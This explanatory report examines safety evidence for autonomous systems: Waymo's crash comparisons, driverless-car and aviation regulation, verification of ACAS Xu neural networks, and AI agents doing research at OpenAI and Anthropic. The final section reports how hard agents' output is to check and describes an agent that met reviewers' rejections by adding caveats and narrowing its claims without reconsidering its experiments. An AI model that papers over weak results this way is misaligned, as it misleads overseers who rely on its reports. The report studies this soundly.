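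The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. Waymo assumes that human drivers there would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27, or 1.87 after adjusting for unreported crashes. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because their figure covers the whole urbanised area and Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars work. Weighting by location is reasonable, since busy streets have more crashes, but it could greatly affect the estimated safety benefit. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 90% below its own benchmark but 64% below the adjusted figure of 1.87.

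### Objections to the comparison

Critics quoted by Infobae object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the results may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study of 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo. Bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers overall, and 90% less frequent than for people driving recent models with modern safety features. The second comparison addresses the objection about old cars but not the one about distracted drivers, who are in both human groups.

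Another objection is that a driverless car is often empty, so it has fewer people to injure. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect of this, using crashes from all the companies that report to NHTSA. Someone was injured in 44% of the comparable driverless crashes when the car was occupied and 14% when it was empty, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes.

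Jang's figures describe how severe crashes are once they happen, so they don't show that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage isn't real. If Waymo's empty cars had caused injuries as often per crash as occupied ones did in Jang's sample, Waymo would have had roughly 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would have been about 72% instead of 82%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

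The adjustment for unreported crashes matters about as much. Without it, human drivers would have had 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. Removing the benefit of empty cars as well would still leave a 59% reduction. That figure is deliberately pessimistic, since people clearly do fail to report some crashes.

### What the miles cannot settle

Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but the company says it still has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. That September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Arizona, fell, and died after another car hit him.

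Neither death appears to be the software's fault, but human benchmarks also include crashes in which a driver was blameless. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six in the distance that Waymo has driven. (This is higher than RAND's figure partly because one death can involve several vehicles.) If Waymo's true rate were the same, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 2%, low enough to conclude that Waymo does better. The chance of seeing two or fewer would be about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. Because a single crash can change the conclusion, it is still uncertain whether Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers.

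Waymo also combines crashes from every version of its software, because splitting them up would leave too few for each version. Data from older versions could therefore hide a recent decline in safety for some time. The results also do not apply to snow, most freeway driving or other companies. Other operators publish little or no mileage, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that no common standard exists for comparing their safety claims.

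Even without mileage data, researchers can compare the kinds of crashes that companies report. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes and collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path each make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of crashes with human drivers. These shares don't show how often driverless cars crash, because they would stay the same if every kind of crash were ten times as frequent.

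### What a safety case adds

New software has no driving record when it is released, so its developer needs other reasons to believe it is safe. A safety case sets out these reasons. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate. Developers choose their own claims, and an independent assessor checks the argument for gaps. Developers must also choose measurements that would show during operation if a claim is false.

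Waymo's safety case is meant to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or the way the service operates, and sets acceptance criteria for them. It tests each new version against these criteria before release. It then uses the crash record to check whether the process worked, and treats good results as grounds for confidence when it moves into new areas.

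Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which driverless cars haven't yet driven enough miles to provide. But the sample includes only situations that human drivers handled badly. It leaves out the far more common situations that people handle without trouble, where software might make a new kind of mistake.

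A description of the method lets outsiders judge whether the argument makes sense, but not whether a particular release met the criteria or how strict the criteria were. Teoh and colleagues make the related point that a crash rate lower than human drivers' does not in itself make a fleet safe.

### Failures that an average hides

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a standard way to reach a safe state, and it would have been sensible after a side impact.

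Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of that year.

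Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, and the crash in which a woman was dragged under a car is just one of them. Their table would look the same if the car had stopped properly, as long as the injury fell into the same category. All such tables also depend on companies reporting their crashes honestly.

Some dangerous behaviour does not appear in crash figures. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymos illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the software. The district recorded further violations after Waymo had begun updating the cars. Nobody had been hurt, so the incidents did not affect the company's injury rate, but a safety case that tracked how often cars passed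 stopped buses would have exposed the problem.

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near a school in California and caused minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, opened an inquiry. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 miles per hour. If so, the Waymo hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy that a human driver would have. However, the estimate is for a human who was also driving at 17 miles per hour, and a careful driver might have gone more slowly past parked cars outside a school.

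The robotics engineer Phil Koopman, quoted by Infobae, argues that summary figures can be used as public relations to play down unusual failures. The averages are still needed, because without them a few alarming incidents could hide the injuries that a fleet prevents. But they don't explain why a particular failure happened, which is what investigators need to find out.

### Oversight without a driver

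When a Waymo encounters something it can't interpret, it can contact a remote assistant, who provides information about the scene. The software continues to drive. The assistant's job is much less demanding than supervising a car at speed, because the car can often wait for the answer. Waymo says an outside auditor found the programme consistent with good industry practice.

Remote help works best if cars need it at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo later explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation. So many requests arrived at the same time that answers were delayed, and some cars blocked the streets while they waited. A company that plans for the average number of requests may have too few assistants when requests surge.

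Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The totals can mislead because they include minor collisions. Waymo had 797 reported crashes in six months, according to Infobae, but in 41% of the collisions Waymo has analysed, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mile per hour. Since June 2025, the rules have excluded more crashes that cause only minor damage. They still do not require companies to report their mileage, and the records do not distinguish between a remote assistant who gives advice and a remote operator who controls the car. Teoh and colleagues recommend changing both.

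The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions and checked the results against other fields in the reports. Damage locations showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. In 18% of the crashes in which an airbag deployed, the description didn't mention it clearly enough for the model to classify the crash as reportable. Regulators therefore shouldn't rely on the descriptions alone, though the omissions don't prove that companies conceal anything, since people often leave out what they have already entered elsewhere on a form.

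If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order a recall. A software recall may mean sending an update to every car, which can fix the whole fleet much faster than replacing parts in a garage.

Legal responsibility also has to shift, because a driverless car has no driver for police to fine. Since July 2026, California has allowed officers to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. After an injury, a court may have to decide whether the manufacturer, the operator or another road user was responsible. Waymo does not publish its own view of who was at fault in its crashes because it considers fault a legal question.

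### British, international and US rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than Waymo's comparison, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody has a good estimate of careful drivers' crash rate. If it were half the average, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 64%. If the pessimistic assumptions about empty cars and unreported crashes also held, the reduction would be only 18%. The evidence that Waymo outperforms the average driver is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it would meet the British standard.

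Under the Act, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is in control, though they may have to take over when asked. Vehicles without such a person need a licensed operator. It can be a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or to give false information, which is relevant to what Cruise did. Most of this is not yet in operation. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with a separate permit scheme for earlier passenger pilots.

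Regulation 157, one of the United Nations vehicle rules that many countries apply, has been in force since 2021. It covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while a driver remains available. The car must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins to stop. That would be enough for the typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, but not for the slowest.

A broader UN regulation would also cover cars without a driver. An expert group approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's main forum on vehicle rules for a vote in June. Under the draft, manufacturers must have a safety case and an audited safety management system, pass tests, and monitor their vehicles in use. The experts prepared two versions because countries such as Britain and Germany approve vehicle types before sale, while the United States does not.

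US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but not how well software drives. A company that wants to remove the steering wheel may need an exemption, but one that adds driverless software to an ordinary car generally does not. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls after the cars are on the road, and the states decide whether to require permits. This approach allowed Waymo to collect evidence that no simulator could have provided, though other road users bore the risk.

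### What British industry still calls unsolved

TechWorks' *UK CAM Research Agenda* lists the research that people in the British industry and universities want for "connected and automated mobility". They want better ways to verify and validate vehicles in their operational design domains, both in simulation and on test tracks. They also want databases of scenarios, and more varied data on edge cases, the situations a car seldom meets in ordinary driving.

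Some of the problems are local. Britain has single-track roads on which drivers use informal signals to decide who should reverse, and "magic" roundabouts made up of several smaller ones. Rural routes add animals, mud and poor phone coverage. Poor coverage affects oversight as well as navigation, because a car that can't reach a remote assistant has to handle the situation by itself or stop in the lane. A British regulator would learn very little about these conditions from hundreds of millions of miles driven in Phoenix and San Francisco.

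The contributors want public money for this research, so they have a reason to emphasise what remains unsolved. They also decline to rank their priorities. But the British law clearly needs one item on the list, a "reference driver model". Engineers would have to describe how a careful and competent driver behaves, including how fast they would pass a row of parked cars outside a school, in enough detail to compare a machine with that driver.

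## Aircraft: approving functions that decide or learn

Aviation regulators want evidence of safety before anyone boards, whereas US road regulators mostly judge driverless software after it is on the road. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are working out how to approve aircraft software that has learned its task from data, beginning with functions that assist a pilot. It is less clear whether this approach can lead to the approval of passenger aircraft with no pilot.

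### How regulators approve flight software

Engineers first sort each possible system failure into one of five classes by its effects. The class determines the software's design assurance level, which sets how much evidence the developer has to produce.

| Failure class | Typical consequence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The aircraft crashes | A |
| Hazardous | The crew can barely cope, and some people on board may die | B |
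| Major | The crew has much more work, and people may suffer injuries | C |
| Minor | The crew has slightly more work | D |
| No safety effect | None | E |

The level also depends on the aircraft. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, level D may be enough for a system whose failure could make a small drone lose control.

For large passenger aircraft, regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, so regulators rely heavily on how developers write and check the software. Developers trace each requirement for the aircraft down to the code and its tests. The US National Research Council's report *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) describes this process as laborious because it involves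 examining and testing every logical path through the program.

A neural network breaks this chain, as the underwater vehicle's thruster network did, because nobody can trace its learned numbers to a requirement. Code coverage doesn't help much either, because a network's code is largely the same few operations repeated. A single test may run nearly all of it without showing whether the numbers are right.

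### When the pilot and the machine share a decision

Certifiers assess the aircraft, and examiners separately assess the crew. The National Research Council explains that this separation worked in the twentieth century because humans exercised almost all the judgement. The aircraft had to do what the pilot commanded, and the pilot had to give sensible commands, so the two sets of standards were mostly independent.

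Certifying an aircraft and examining its pilot stop being independent when the aircraft makes some of the decisions. Suppose an autopilot has spent an hour correcting for fuel draining faster from one wing than the other. When it can no longer compensate, it sounds a warning and disengages, and the aircraft starts to roll. A certifier has confirmed that the autopilot disengages as designed, and an examiner has confirmed that the pilot can recover from a roll. But neither has tested a pilot who has had nothing to do for an hour and doesn't know about the fuel, so the combination may fail even though the aircraft and the pilot each passed.

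The 2014 committee described this weakness in real autopilots, which disengage when something goes wrong and can leave the crew with more work than anyone could reasonably handle. It also cited FAA findings that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation, hesitate to intervene, and confuse one autopilot mode with another.

The committee wanted tests of the whole system, including its operators. It also called for research into how long an aircraft can safely fly unsupervised. An operator might, for example, check the aircraft every 15 minutes or respond only to alerts. With regular checks, the evidence must show that the aircraft can handle any fault alone for up to 15 minutes. With alerts, it must show that the aircraft can detect its own faults, because nobody will respond to one it misses.

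### EASA's levels and building blocks

The Air Current notes that EASA published its first AI roadmap more than four years before the FAA did. The current version of EASA's roadmap dates from May 2023. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out four levels based on how people and the system divide the work. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | What the system does | Possible example |
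|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting sensor records after a flight |
| 1: assistance | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Marking the runway on a pilot's display |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Lowering the landing gear while the pilot supervises |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flying a cargo drone that nobody is watching |

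Certifiers still need the failure classes because the levels don't measure danger. A Level 1 display that marks the runway in the wrong place could cause a crash, while a Level 3 drone over an empty field might harm nobody.

A system can also move from Level 2 to Level 3 during a flight. AIN's *EASA addresses AI implementation updated concept paper* (2024) describes one of EASA's Level 2 examples, a virtual copilot called Proxima that could make it easier to fly with a single pilot. Proxima can manage failures and monitor the pilot's workload and physical state. But if it detects that the only pilot has collapsed, it no longer has the human oversight that made it a Level 2 system, and it would have to work as a Level 3 system until landing. Evidence gathered with a healthy pilot would therefore not be enough.

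EASA builds trustworthiness from four blocks, which overlap with the European expert group's seven requirements of 2019:

- AI assurance, including control of the data
- Transparency and explainability
- Human oversight and human factors
- Ethics and societal acceptance

AI assurance is meant to supply much of the evidence that traceability no longer provides. Developers have to show that the training data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. For a runway detector, they might list 10 kinds of weather, 20 positions of the sun, 50 types of runway and 10 angles of approach. That makes 100,000 combinations, some of them impossible. A million photographs would average ten per combination, but if most came from sunny airports, many combinations would have none. Developers would also need to test the detector on images not used in training and check that small changes to an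 image do not change its output.

EASA points out that a person "in the loop" can oversee a system effectively only if that person has suitable training, a timely alert and a workable way to take over.

### The 2025 proposal and what it leaves out

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. It responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA also hopes the framework will make it easier to introduce AI in parts of aviation that the Act does not single out.

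The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, and applies to systems that learn from data. These include systems that use supervised learning, in which developers give the software examples with the correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which the software looks for patterns without being given the answers. The proposal does not cover Level 3.

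EASA addressed Level 3 in June 2026, in a draft of the third issue of its concept paper on AI. EASA describes Level 3 as including cases where the human user is working remotely or absent. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which includes BDI agents. The agency accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

Symbolic AI came later, even though an examiner can read the reasons for a symbolic program's output more easily than those for a neural network's. The likely explanation is demand, since designers told the FAA they wanted AI mainly for complex algorithms and image processing.

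EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. Its September 2026 conference paper lists neither that proposal nor a final version of the first proposal among the agency's recent work. Manufacturers therefore know roughly what evidence EASA will want for a learned assistant, but the requirements could still change. For aircraft that fly without supervision, the only guidance is a draft concept paper.

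### How the FAA's approach differs

The FAA helped EASA's rulemaking group prepare the 2025 proposal, and both agencies want to begin with modest functions. But the FAA leaves the ethical use of AI out of its roadmap and deliberately avoids speaking of trust in AI. It holds that AI can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot". The agency worries that words like "trust" and "copilot" blur the designer's responsibility and lead pilots to expect the machine to fail in the ways a person would. Joanna Bryson also objected to calling machines "trustworthy" because it blurs the designer's responsibility.

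The FAA wants to avoid phrases like EASA's "human-AI teaming". The two agencies probably differ less in the evidence they require than in their vocabulary. For instance, the FAA leaves ethics out of its roadmap but still says that a pilot-health monitor must work for the whole community of pilots. A monitor that works less well for some ethnic groups might miss a pilot who is losing consciousness, so the FAA treats this bias as a safety fault.

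The FAA also sharply distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed while in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, though it still needs new methods of showing that a system complies. Each update to learned AI counts as a new version that needs its own evidence. Learning AI might need new regulations, and the FAA gives it a lower priority.

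Most developers plan to freeze a version of their software and have it certified, according to Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*. This makes the evidence easier to interpret, but it can delay repairs. If engineers find a dangerous mistake in the fleet's records, they may correct the software in a day and then need months to show that the correction has not caused another.

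In one method the FAA is exploring with NASA, developers argue that a system has three properties. *Intent* means the stated behaviour is what people actually need, *correctness* means the system behaves as stated, and *innocuity* means anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Engineers can find and delete code in ordinary software that serves no requirement, but in a neural network an unwanted behaviour may depend on the same parameters as the wanted behaviours.

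The FAA is also considering runtime assurance, and asks why the safe backup shouldn't be the main system if it can guarantee safe performance. The usual reason is that the backup is less useful. For example, a backup that abandons every doubtful landing might be very safe as long as the fuel lasts, but it would abandon many landings that a good airline pilot would complete.

### A neural network that advises which way to turn

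Unmanned aircraft need an equivalent of a pilot's ability to see and avoid other aircraft. *Testimony of John K. Lauber*, which presented the 2014 study to Congress, called this ability the cornerstone of collision avoidance. ACAS Xu, part of the ACAS X family, is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

The system was developed around a large lookup table that gives advice for each situation. To save memory and time, researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table, as *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) explains. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and its heading, and chooses one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 adjustable numbers.

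*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for proving properties of such networks and tested it on these 45, an early prototype. The software searches a chosen range of inputs for one that violates a property, and proves the property for that range if it shows that none exists.

Splitting all 300 neurons into negative and positive cases would produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the software can often avoid these splits by at first allowing a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its total, then correcting the inconsistencies as it runs.

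*Reluplex* reports proofs of several properties. For example, the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if it is close enough and on a collision course.

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* used a different method to check the networks for properties from a list of ten, and found violations. A violation means that at least one input in the range produces the wrong advice. This shows that training a network to imitate a table does not guarantee the desired properties, though it doesn't show how often an aircraft would encounter that input.

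Engineers can try to repair such a network, which is the subject of *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022). But changing its parameters may also affect its advice in other situations, so they would have to prove the other properties again before using the repaired version.

### From correct advice to a safe distance

Even a network with every property on the list might not prevent a collision. Suppose two aircraft are flying straight towards each other, each at 125 metres per second, and one begins to turn at 3 degrees per second while the other holds its course. The gap between them as they pass depends on when the turn begins.

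| Distance when the turn begins | Time left | Approximate gap when they pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 12 s | 460 m |
| 1.7 km | 6.8 s | 150 m |
| 1 km | 4 s | 50 m |

If engineers want the aircraft to stay at least 150 metres apart, a proof that the network always advises a turn when they are within 1 kilometre of each other is too weak, because the network could advise no turn at greater distances. A proof for every distance up to 3 kilometres would be more useful, but the property that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" does not specify which way to turn. A network that advises turning left when the other aircraft is slightly to the left would also satisfy that property.

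To rule this out, engineers could verify the direction of the turn as well. They could also combine the network with a model of the aircraft's motion and use reachability analysis, as researchers did for the underwater vehicle. Either result would hold only if sensors reported the other aircraft's position accurately. *Reluplex* also treats numbers as exact, but an aircraft's computer rounds them, so engineers would have to show that rounding cannot change the advice.

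These networks are still among the easier learned systems to approve, because they have only five inputs and engineers can compare their advice with the original table. In the FAA's terms, they are an efficient substitute for a known calculation. A network that detects aircraft in camera images has far more inputs, and engineers have no table of correct answers to compare it with.

### An emergency landing without the pilot

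An emergency landing system can take over completely from the pilot without using a neural network. In 2020, the FAA approved a light aircraft with Autoland, a system made by the US electronics company Garmin. A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button if the pilot collapses, and it can also start automatically if the pilot stops responding. It chooses a suitable runway, informs air traffic control, lands the aircraft and brings it to a stop.

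Autoland removes the pilot's role, but only in one situation. In Fisher and colleagues' terms, it combines a high level of autonomy with a narrow scope. The ACAS Xu networks only give advice, so they have less authority, but the evidence for them is harder to produce because their behaviour is learned.

The narrow scope also makes the required reliability much easier to demonstrate. Suppose pilots become incapacitated once per million flight hours, and the landing system fails once in 1,000 uses. An incapacitated pilot and a failed landing would occur together once per billion hours. Testers could show with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is no higher than this by completing about 3,000 landings without a failure, many of them in a simulator if it is realistic enough. If the same system landed the aircraft on every one-hour flight, it would fail once every 1,000 hours, a million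 times as often.

If a false alarm made the system take over from a healthy pilot once every 10,000 hours and nobody cancelled the takeover, failed landings would occur once every 10 million hours, 100 times the target rate. The pilot's ability to switch the system off is therefore an important safeguard, which an aircraft without a pilot would not have.

### The steps towards 2045

The National Research Council and the FAA have described the technical advances needed for wider autonomy. Their roadmaps together suggest the following steps, though neither presents them as a single plan.

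| Step | Advance it depends on | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Learned functions whose failure would be minor | Agreed ways to test a fixed network | Individual projects under way in 2024 |
| Learned functions whose failure could be catastrophic | Evidence that rules out harmful unexpected behaviour | Shared methods possible in 2027–2029, with focused research |
| Systems that learn in service | Assurance that covers the learning process itself | Still early research until at least 2027 |
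| Flight without continuous supervision | Recovery from faults and avoidance of other aircraft without human help | No date |

The dates come from the FAA's 2024 estimates of three to five years for critical learned functions and more than three years for systems that learn in service. The last row comes from the 2014 study, whose committee ranked flight without continuous supervision among its four most urgent and difficult research projects.

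NASA has looked further ahead, in a roadmap for verifying and validating autonomy up to 2045 that it wrote with Boeing, Collins, GE and three US universities. *Autonomy Verification & Validation Roadmap and Vision 2045*, from the University of Texas at Austin's Center for Autonomy, covers autonomous aircraft in "advanced air mobility", a term that includes new services such as air taxis. The roadmap begins with present difficulties in verification, proposes research to overcome them, and describes the technologies this research might make possible. Two of the main difficulties are verifying software that learns from data and verifying machines that work alongside people.

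This order makes sense because new aircraft depend on the evidence that regulators will accept. Ballin (2016), in *ARMD Strategic Thrust 6*, set out an earlier NASA plan to pursue research problems, practical products and strategies for progress in parallel instead. Working in parallel lets engineers learn what evidence they need by building something, but they may finish an aircraft that nobody knows how to certify. The 2045 horizon is close to the 2024 verification workshop's estimate that self-verifying systems were more than 20 years away.

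### Will small steps lead to full autonomy?

The 2014 committee expected autonomy to enter aviation gradually, and there are good precedents. Regulators once had no established way to certify electronic flight controls or composite materials, and they developed one for each. AIA, the trade association of US aerospace manufacturers, argues that delay is the greater danger, because rules that do not adapt will hold back autonomous aircraft and make the United States lose its lead. Its members would profit from faster approval, but delay would do real harm if the new systems were safer than pilots.

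Supporters of gradual approval can also argue that a machine may not need all of a pilot's judgement, because fewer situations require improvisation as regulators approve more functions. An aircraft that can avoid collisions, recover from common faults and land by itself could respond to almost anything else by flying to the nearest runway.

But some emergencies make that impossible, such as a loss of engine power just after take-off or damage that changes how the aircraft handles. The committee acknowledged that current safety methods rely heavily on people to deal with events nobody anticipated. Suppose a crew meets a dangerous event of this kind once every 100,000 flight hours. To keep the resulting crashes to one per billion hours, a machine could mishandle only one event in 10,000. Confirming this would take about 30,000 such events without a failure. Testers can't stage events that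 nobody has thought of, as they can stage 3,000 landings with an unresponsive pilot, and waiting for 30,000 to happen would take 3 billion flight hours. Dividing the work into functions has made the rest of the problem easier to test, but not the handling of unanticipated events.

Human pilots might not meet that standard either. If crews mishandled one such event in 100, a machine would need about 300 events without a failure to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would encounter that many in two years. While the crew flew the aircraft, the software could record what it would have done. These records would be weaker evidence than a real test, because nobody would see the results of following the software's decisions, but investigators could reconstruct many of the events in a simulator.

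Gradual approval could therefore lead to full autonomy if regulators accept comparing the machine with human crews in how it handles unanticipated events. If they hold it to the target they set for equipment, gradual approval will probably stop short of pilotless passenger flights, at least with present methods. Drones over empty land could become fully autonomous much sooner. The 2014 committee suggested keeping them inside a virtual boundary, enforced by a system that regulators could certify even if they had not certified the rest of the drone. If such a drone met something its designers had not foreseen, it could simply come down.

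## AI agents intended to do research without people

An AI agent that does research is a program built around a language model. It reads papers, writes code, runs experiments on a company's computers and reports the results. Unlike a drone in flight, it can usually be stopped mid-task without causing physical damage. Its mistakes are harder to notice than a drone's, because a false conclusion can look much like a true one. Several AI companies want such agents to take over part of their own research, including developing the next generation of agents.

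### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI has the most explicit timetable. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, as The Information reported. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

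OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a model. The AI researcher planned for 2028 would also work "under human supervision", but a person would supervise a line of research instead of directing each task. Neither system would be fully autonomous in the strict sense, because a person may still have to step in.

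The plan is still unusually ambitious because the automated researcher would help improve AI itself. This process, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI hopes automated researchers could also work on safety, but admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### What the agents finish alone

OpenAI's evidence for the intern comes from its own staff's use of coding agents. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That is consistent with working "under human direction", but it means many of the successes show what an agent and a researcher can do together.

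OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that between March and October the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of work; iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the figures for technical questions and training environments.

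| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

All these figures are self-reported. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The company also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. The figures understate progress if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

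An agent that usually fails can still save time if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a researcher delegates 20 tasks that would each take six hours, and the agent completes seven. That saves 42 hours, but the researcher has to check all 20 results to find the seven that are right. If each check takes one hour, the net saving is 22 hours. If each takes three, the researcher loses 18 hours. Seeing that a training run has crashed may take a minute, but checking whether an experiment supports its conclusion can take nearly as long as repeating the experiment.

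Researchers also have less time to check each hour of agents' work. According to iXBT, agents at OpenAI now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day reviewing those 46 or so hours of work would have roughly ten minutes for each hour.

Research ideas still come mostly from people. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited humans with all the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed solutions jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

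### Anthropic's figures and an outside estimate

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People supervise the work that Claude leads. The percentage measures how much responsibility the company gives the model, not how often the model is right.

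Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

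Staff told METR that research progress still came mainly from AI-assisted work rather than fully autonomous contributions. This is compatible with the 26% figure if people still correct much of the work that Claude leads. A laboratory can double its pace with unreliable agents if its researchers catch the failures with little effort, so a faster pace is weak evidence that the agents could safely work without the researchers.

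### Two open questions for an agent

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the most direct independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing credit. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

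The agent did all the engineering. It surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers the team surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main weakness was judgement. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, it tried a few ways of detecting the change, found that they failed, and concluded that no method of that kind would work. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. In some 15 rounds of review, another AI agent accepted neither paper. The research agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, when it should have reconsidered the experiments.

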